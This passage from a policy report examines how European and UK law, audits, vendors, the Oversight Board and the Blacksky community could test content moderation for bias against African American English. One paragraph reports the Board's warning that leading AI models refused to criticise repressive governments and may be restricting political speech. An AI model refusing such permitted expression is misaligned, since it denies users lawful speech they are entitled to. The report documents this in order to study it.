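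A platform could reply that the DSA lets it choose the method, and that a written analysis by its own staff is enough. The two sides could also disagree about when an assessment is required. Replacing human reviewers with language models might count as a new feature with a critical impact on users' rights, which would require an assessment beforehand. A routine update to a classifier probably would not count, although it could change the treatment of a dialect just as much.

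The DSA also does not require companies to calculate the error rates they report from posts labelled by independent speakers of the dialect. A rate based only on decisions reversed on appeal would miss many wrongful removals. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report their moderators' linguistic expertise, but a moderator who is fluent in English may not understand AAE.

Individual users in the EU have rights that would help an AAE speaker more directly. A platform must tell a user why it removed her post or reduced its visibility, and whether it used automation. It can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. These rules address hidden reductions in visibility, but each user still sees only her own case.

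The Commission has begun to enforce some of the duties that outside testers would rely on. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that Meta's appeal system did not let users explain their objections properly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, but neither action was about unequal error rates.

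The DSA is also unlikely to lead to tests of AAE in particular, because it covers risks in the EU, where relatively few people speak it. European regulators have more reason to ask about other dialects. They could be interested in Kim and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's service caught less toxic content in Egyptian Arabic and Bavarian than in the standard varieties. AAE speakers would benefit only if platforms extended the same testing to their American users.

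### Europe's laws on AI, personal data and equality

The EU's AI Act requires risk management and checks for biased data in high-risk AI systems, but moderation of social media posts is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and policing. The Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, but these apply to the model itself and don't require testing how a platform uses it to moderate.

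The AI Act bans systems that categorise individual people by biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their race. It may therefore prohibit one possible repair, in which a platform guesses users' race from profile photographs to decide whether they can use a reclaimed slur.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, and the EU's highest court has held that this can include sensitive information inferred from other data. Labelling live accounts as probably Black in order to test a moderation system would therefore be legally risky. Paying dialect speakers to write test posts, with their explicit consent, largely avoids this risk.

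The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect racial discrimination in services available to the public. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive does not require companies to test anything in advance. But in a lawsuit over moderation, a dialect test could help show the disadvantage, and evidence that the platform had ignored a cheap fix would suggest that the disparity was unnecessary.

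### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly requires platforms to deal with illegal content and material harmful to children, so it puts more pressure on them to catch abuse than to avoid wrongful removals. It still requires all the user-to-user services it covers to have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, and to let users complain about removals. The largest, which the Act calls Category 1 services, must also assess how a proposed measure would affect users' freedom of expression, and publish the assessment.

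A dialect test would fit well into that assessment, since software that misreads a dialect restricts its speakers' lawful speech. The Act doesn't require such a test, and a platform might satisfy the duty by discussing wrongful removals in general terms.

The regulator, Ofcom, can be more specific. When it recommends in a code of practice that platforms use software to detect content, the Act requires it to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. Ofcom may also set out principles in the code to ensure those qualities. It could use this power to recommend error rates by dialect without new legislation. A platform would not have to follow the recommendation if it could show that another way of complying with the Act works.

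The Equality Act 2010 is the more direct route for a user. It prohibits service providers from discriminating by race, directly or indirectly. Its test for indirect discrimination is much the same as the EU directive's and does not require proof of intent. A Black user could argue that a platform's classifier puts people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, and the platform would then have to justify the classifier as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. She would need evidence linking the dialect to ethnic origin, and in Britain the dialect would more often be Multicultural London English or Jamaican English than AAE. She might also have to show that the Act applies to a company that runs its moderation from abroad.

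## Who could run the tests and act on them

The law mostly doesn't require dialect testing, so someone has to volunteer to do it, pay for it or insist on it. A platform knows its own system best, and outsiders usually see much less of it, but the platform also has the most to lose from a bad result. The table compares seven possible testers.

| Who tests | Access to the system | Who sees the result | What follows from a failure |
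|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own staff | Full, including thresholds and removed posts | Managers | Managers delay the release, or ignore the result |
| An independent auditor | Whatever the platform agrees to | The public, if the platform agrees | Recommendations and bad publicity |
| Outside researchers | Services open to customers, and any data platforms share | Anyone | Bad publicity |
| The seller of a moderation service | Full access to the model, but not to how customers use it | Customers, if the seller publishes it | Customers change the threshold or leave |
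| A business that buys the service | The scores it receives | The buyer | The buyer demands a repair or leaves |
| The Oversight Board | Confidential access to Meta's system | The Board, then the public in part | Recommendations to Meta |
| A community that moderates itself | Full access to its own system | Its members | Members change the rules or the moderators |

These can work together. An auditor could supply the test posts, for example, while the platform's staff run them through the system.

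### The platform's own release check

A platform's staff can test the exact system they plan to release, at the thresholds it will use, before anyone loses a post. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) describes Fairness Flow, a Facebook tool that checked for gaps in a model's training data and compared the accuracy of its predictions for different groups. During India's 2019 general election, Facebook used it to check that a model that picked out political posts for human review was equally accurate across languages and regions. Facebook could have compared the accuracy of its models on AAE and SAE in much the same way.

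But Facebook did not require its teams to use Fairness Flow. Some teams had no access to it, and the company had used it only a limited number of times. Managers who want to launch a system may also decide what to do about a bad result. The Hill reported that employees accused Facebook's managers of suppressing a bad result at Instagram. Such results would be harder to suppress if staff had to send them to someone outside the team that built the system, such as the company's directors or an outside auditor.

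Under the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups relaunched in 2021, platforms should automate moderation only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the process. EFF explains that this standard covers finding posts, removing them and suspending accounts, even if a person reviews the system's decisions.

Confidence in a process is different from a classifier's confidence in a label. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a very high toxicity score, but only a test can show how often such labels are wrong for AAE speakers. The principles, though, don't set an acceptable error rate, and a company could call itself confident without testing anything.

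In July 2026, York and McSherry built on these principles in eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers. They said companies should audit their systems for bias, use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and have people decide appeals promptly. Companies should also assess how their moderation affects human rights, publish the results, and hold outside vendors to the same standards. Lawmakers, they wrote, should avoid laws that effectively force platforms to automate moderation.

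Meta is already moving away from the recommendation on human moderators. The recommendations do not specify who should carry out the bias audits or whether companies should publish error rates for each group. A company could therefore follow their wording by having its own staff run an audit and keeping the results private.

### The Facebook civil rights audit

The closest precedent for an independent audit is Facebook's civil rights audit, which ran from May 2018 to July 2020. Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pressed for it, and Facebook's *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) describes the company as the first in social media to agree to one. Laura Murphy, a civil rights and civil liberties leader, ran the audit with a team led by Megan Cacace from the law firm Relman Colfax. They gathered the concerns of more than 100 organisations.

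A 2019 report by Facebook's civil rights auditors listed the three complaints about moderation that civil rights groups raised most often. The first it listed was wrongful removal through over-enforcement of the hate speech rules, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook’s civil rights audit progress report outlines recent changes & recommendations* (2019).

Facebook tried two changes to human review to reduce such errors. One let reviewers specialise in a few kinds of violation instead of checking each post against every rule. The other was a new tool with which reviewers answered a series of questions before deciding whether a post broke the rules. With the standard tool, they decided first and then gave the reason. Facebook reported that specialists made fewer wrongful removals, and it planned to use the question-based tool for all suspected hate speech in North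 America.

The company also clarified its guidance on reclaimed slurs and on posts that condemn hate speech, and its review tool began showing reviewers other meanings of a possible slur. These changes could have helped Black users, but Murphy and Cacace relied on Facebook's account of them and printed no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many wrongful removals the changes prevented.

The Facebook audit did best on publicity, one of the four principles that Bloch-Wehba and colleagues propose for audits. Facebook had not committed to publishing anything when the work began, but under pressure from advocates it released three reports, some of them sharply critical.

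The audit's main weakness was limited access. Murphy and Cacace could not judge whether Facebook's efforts against algorithmic bias worked, partly because the efforts were new and partly because the auditors had not seen their full details. The chapter on algorithmic bias describes tools, teams and consultations but contains no error rates by race or dialect. Urgent events, including the pandemic, also took up so much time that the auditors could not fully assess how Facebook dealt with harassment.

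The audit also covered only the main Facebook app in the United States, so it left out a serious case, the disputed Instagram research on account bans. That research dates from mid-2019, when the audit was under way, according to The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users*. An auditor with access to Instagram could have examined both the researchers' method and the modified rules.

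Murphy and Cacace urged Facebook to make its fairness checks mandatory for every team that builds models and to test existing models regularly. Facebook had pointed out that experts disagreed about how to measure bias and whether companies should collect data on race. The auditors replied that Facebook could not wait for the experts to agree, which might never happen.

An audit of dialect disparity could avoid some of these difficulties. The auditor could bring posts that AAE speakers had written and labelled, watch the company run them through its system, and publish the error rates. The auditor wouldn't need data on users' race or access to the model's inner workings, but would need proof that the company had tested the system it was about to release, with the same settings. The auditor would also need to repeat the test after major changes.

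### What Facebook did after the audit

The audit produced 117 recommendations and actions. In November 2021, Facebook's newly renamed parent company, Meta (2021), reported that it had implemented 65 of them. Another 42 were in progress or ongoing, the company was still considering eight, and it had rejected two. It had completed none of the seven on algorithmic bias, with five in progress or ongoing and two needing further evaluation.

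The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021) praised Meta for examining its practices but called for more substantial work. The coalition could criticise Meta publicly but had no power to make it accept the remaining recommendations.

*An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) seemed to show rapid progress since the previous update. It reported that Meta had implemented 97 of the 117 items or was treating them as ongoing work. Eleven more were in progress, three were under evaluation, and Meta had declined six.

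The rise from 65 to 97 is misleading because Meta changed its categories. In 2021 it grouped ongoing work with items in progress, and in 2023 it grouped ongoing work with finished items. The total number of items finished, ongoing or in progress was 107 in 2021 and 108 in 2023. Over the same period, the number Meta had turned down rose from two to six. Austin's example of ongoing work was consulting outside experts on AI bias, and he doesn't say in his update whether Meta ever made bias testing mandatory.

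Meta created a civil rights team, which had nine full-time employees in 2021. It began developing Project Height, a framework to help product teams find civil rights problems before a launch. A dialect test would have fit naturally into this framework, but Project Height was still a pilot in March 2023. By then, Meta had disbanded one of the project's internal partners, the Responsible Innovation team. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reported that this happened a year after a Meta vice president had promoted the team's work.

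Roy Austin, who built and led the civil rights team, announced his departure in January 2025 (Axios, 2025). ABA Journal's *Meta will end DEI programs, citing changing 'legal and policy landscape'* describes a memo from the same month in which Meta's vice president of human resources announced the end of its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The executive responsible for following up the audit had left, and no outside auditor remained to check what happened to the work. Ending the programmes does not prove that Meta stopped testing its moderation for bias.

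In 2021 Meta acknowledged that it "can't assess or address what it can't measure" and said it would start by comparing users' experiences by race. Five years later, it still publishes no moderation error rates by race. An audit can start this kind of measurement, and repeated audits would have shown whether Meta finished it.

### Researchers outside the company

Researchers can test a commercial moderation service, as Hartmann and colleagues did, without special access, which makes it hard for the company to steer the results. They can't test Meta's internal systems this way.

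When platforms share data voluntarily, they usually choose which data to share. In 2021 Meta gave researchers access to more than 1.65 million political and social-issue ads that had run in the three months before the 2020 US election. Researchers can use those ads to study campaigns, but not wrongful removals. To study removals, they would need a random sample of removed posts and of posts the system left up. EU law lets approved researchers request such data, but US researchers have no comparable right.

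Research also moves more slowly than companies change their models. Hartmann and colleagues ran their queries in 2024 and published in 2025, and by the end of 2026 one of the five services they tested was about to close. Even when a result is timely, the company faces no penalty beyond bad publicity, so it can publicly dispute the method and keep the system running.

### Sellers of moderation services and their customers

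Most small websites can't build a classifier, so they buy one, and the seller's tests matter more than their own. Hartmann and colleagues want sellers to give better guidance on thresholds and to be more open about their services' limitations. A seller could publish its classifier's false positive and miss rates for AAE and SAE at several thresholds, along with the number and source of the test posts. A website could then look up the error rates at the threshold it uses.

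The seller would also need to name the model version it had tested. Hartmann and colleagues found that such details were often missing. Of the five companies, only Amazon disclosed what type of model its service used. If a seller replaces a model without updating its published error rates, customers may rely on results for a model they no longer use.

A seller can also make its service look good by choosing easy posts for the test. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that its service wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless AAE photo captions in Kim and colleagues' test, but the operator of a website with heated discussions would learn very little from that.

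An outside organisation could prevent this by choosing the test posts and keeping them secret until the test. The seller would still receive the posts when its service scored them, and could train its next model on them. The organisation would therefore have to replace at least some posts for each new round, which would add to the cost.

Running the posts through a service costs almost nothing. At the prices Hartmann and colleagues list, 3,200 posts would have cost $1.28 at Microsoft and, at 200 characters each, $3.20 at Google and 64 cents at Amazon. OpenAI and Perspective charged nothing. The main expense is labelling, at about $13,000 for a test of that size by the earlier estimate.

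A volunteer-run forum shouldn't have to pay that much. One organisation could pay for the labels once, test every major service, and publish the results for all their customers. The forum would only have to choose a service and a threshold. Its own rules might differ from those the annotators applied, so it should still look through some of the posts its filter blocks.

Larger customers could also put the test in their contracts. A newspaper could require error rates by dialect before it signs, notice before the seller changes the model, and the right to leave without penalty if the new version does worse. EFF similarly recommends that companies regularly audit their vendors. The websites now replacing Perspective have an unusually good opportunity to ask for these terms because they haven't yet committed to another seller.

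Contracts protect only customers with enough money to bargain. A small site that uses a free service generally has to accept the provider's standard terms. Buyers may also care more about missed abuse than about wrongful flags, since advertisers can see an offensive comment but not a blocked one. If so, they may demand a low miss rate and give little attention to the false positive rate for AAE.

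### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has some independence from Meta, the company that created it to review individual moderation decisions. Its rulings on whether a post stays up are binding, but Meta may reject its broader recommendations. A finding that Meta's system misreads African American English (AAE) would lead to a recommendation, since it would concern thousands of decisions rather than one.

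The Board asked for more testing soon after Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on advanced AI. In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs welcomed the potential for fewer wrongful removals but warned about inherent bias and coded language. They called for independent oversight and regular audits of how the models perform, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures.

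On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced that it would write industry-wide guidance on moderation by language models. In its call for evidence, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how to test and audit these systems, how to prevent bias when a model interprets context, and when to pass a decision to a person. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It had not published its report by early December.

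That access could allow the Board to arrange tests that academic researchers can't. It could ask Meta to run AAE and SAE versions of the same posts through the system, or have AAE speakers check a sample of real decisions. The Board hasn't announced either test. Confidentiality may limit what it can publish, and if only Meta and the Board can see a test, users and other researchers can't check the result.

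None of the call's six questions mentions dialect. One is about languages for which models have little training data, but AAE may not come up there because it is a variety of English. Respondents who know the subject could raise dialect when they answer the question about bias.

Others are asking the Board to focus on missed abuse. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the Board that a system that lacks context can miss hateful posts that look harmless. For example, some users post a juice box emoji as a code for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. Catching such codes is important, but a system that looks for hidden meanings in unfamiliar expressions could also flag more harmless AAE slang. The Board would need to know how often a system misses abuse and how often it flags harmless posts to tell whether reducing one error had increased the other.

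The Oversight Board has already studied AI models from several companies. After examining their refusals to criticise repressive governments, it warned in July 2026 that leading models might be restricting political speech. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes this as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. Guidance for the whole industry could also extend that influence, but other companies have no obligation to follow it.

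Funding also limits the Board's independence. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Board as Meta-funded. The Board has criticised Meta often enough that its funding is no reason to dismiss its findings. Still, a test of Meta's system would depend on access that Meta controls, so the Board should disclose what it asked to see and what Meta refused.

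### Blacksky and moderation by the community

Some Black users have set up their own moderation instead of waiting for large platforms to test their systems. Their community, Blacksky, is Black-led and uses the same open technology as the social network Bluesky. Its moderators can label posts or accounts, and users can choose to hide labeled content or see a warning.

*Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) describes labels for anti-Black harassment and misogynoir (hatred of Black women). A newer label covers "digital blackface", in which people who aren't Black pose as Black online or use images of Black people to express their own feelings. Members vote on new labels through a tool called People's Assembly. At Facebook, by contrast, executives decided in 2020 which groups the software should protect from attacks.

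Moderators from the community are more likely to recognise AAE and reclaimed slurs, so Blacksky may avoid many of the errors that outsiders make. It is hard to tell how well this works because Lauwerends doesn't report how many posts the moderators labelled, how often users appealed or how many labels were wrong. Blacksky could publish those numbers and have AAE speakers who aren't its moderators check a sample of the decisions.

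To apply the label for digital blackface, a moderator has to judge whether the person behind an account is Black, often from a name, a picture and a way of writing. A Black user who reveals little about herself could get the label by mistake, as could someone who isn't Black but grew up speaking AAE. Familiarity with the dialect would help moderators avoid some of these mistakes, but they still wouldn't know whether the user is Black.

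Running a moderation service also takes money and people, and the work exposes community members to the abuse they are trying to avoid. Blacksky cannot change how other platforms moderate, so a member who also posts on Instagram to reach relatives or customers still depends on Meta's systems there.

Communities like Blacksky could help test automated moderation systems. Their members could write harmless and abusive posts in African American English, label them under a platform's rules and check the results, provided the platform paid them and let them publish what they found. The platform would get test posts from people who know the dialect, and those people would have a say in whether the system is ready to deploy.
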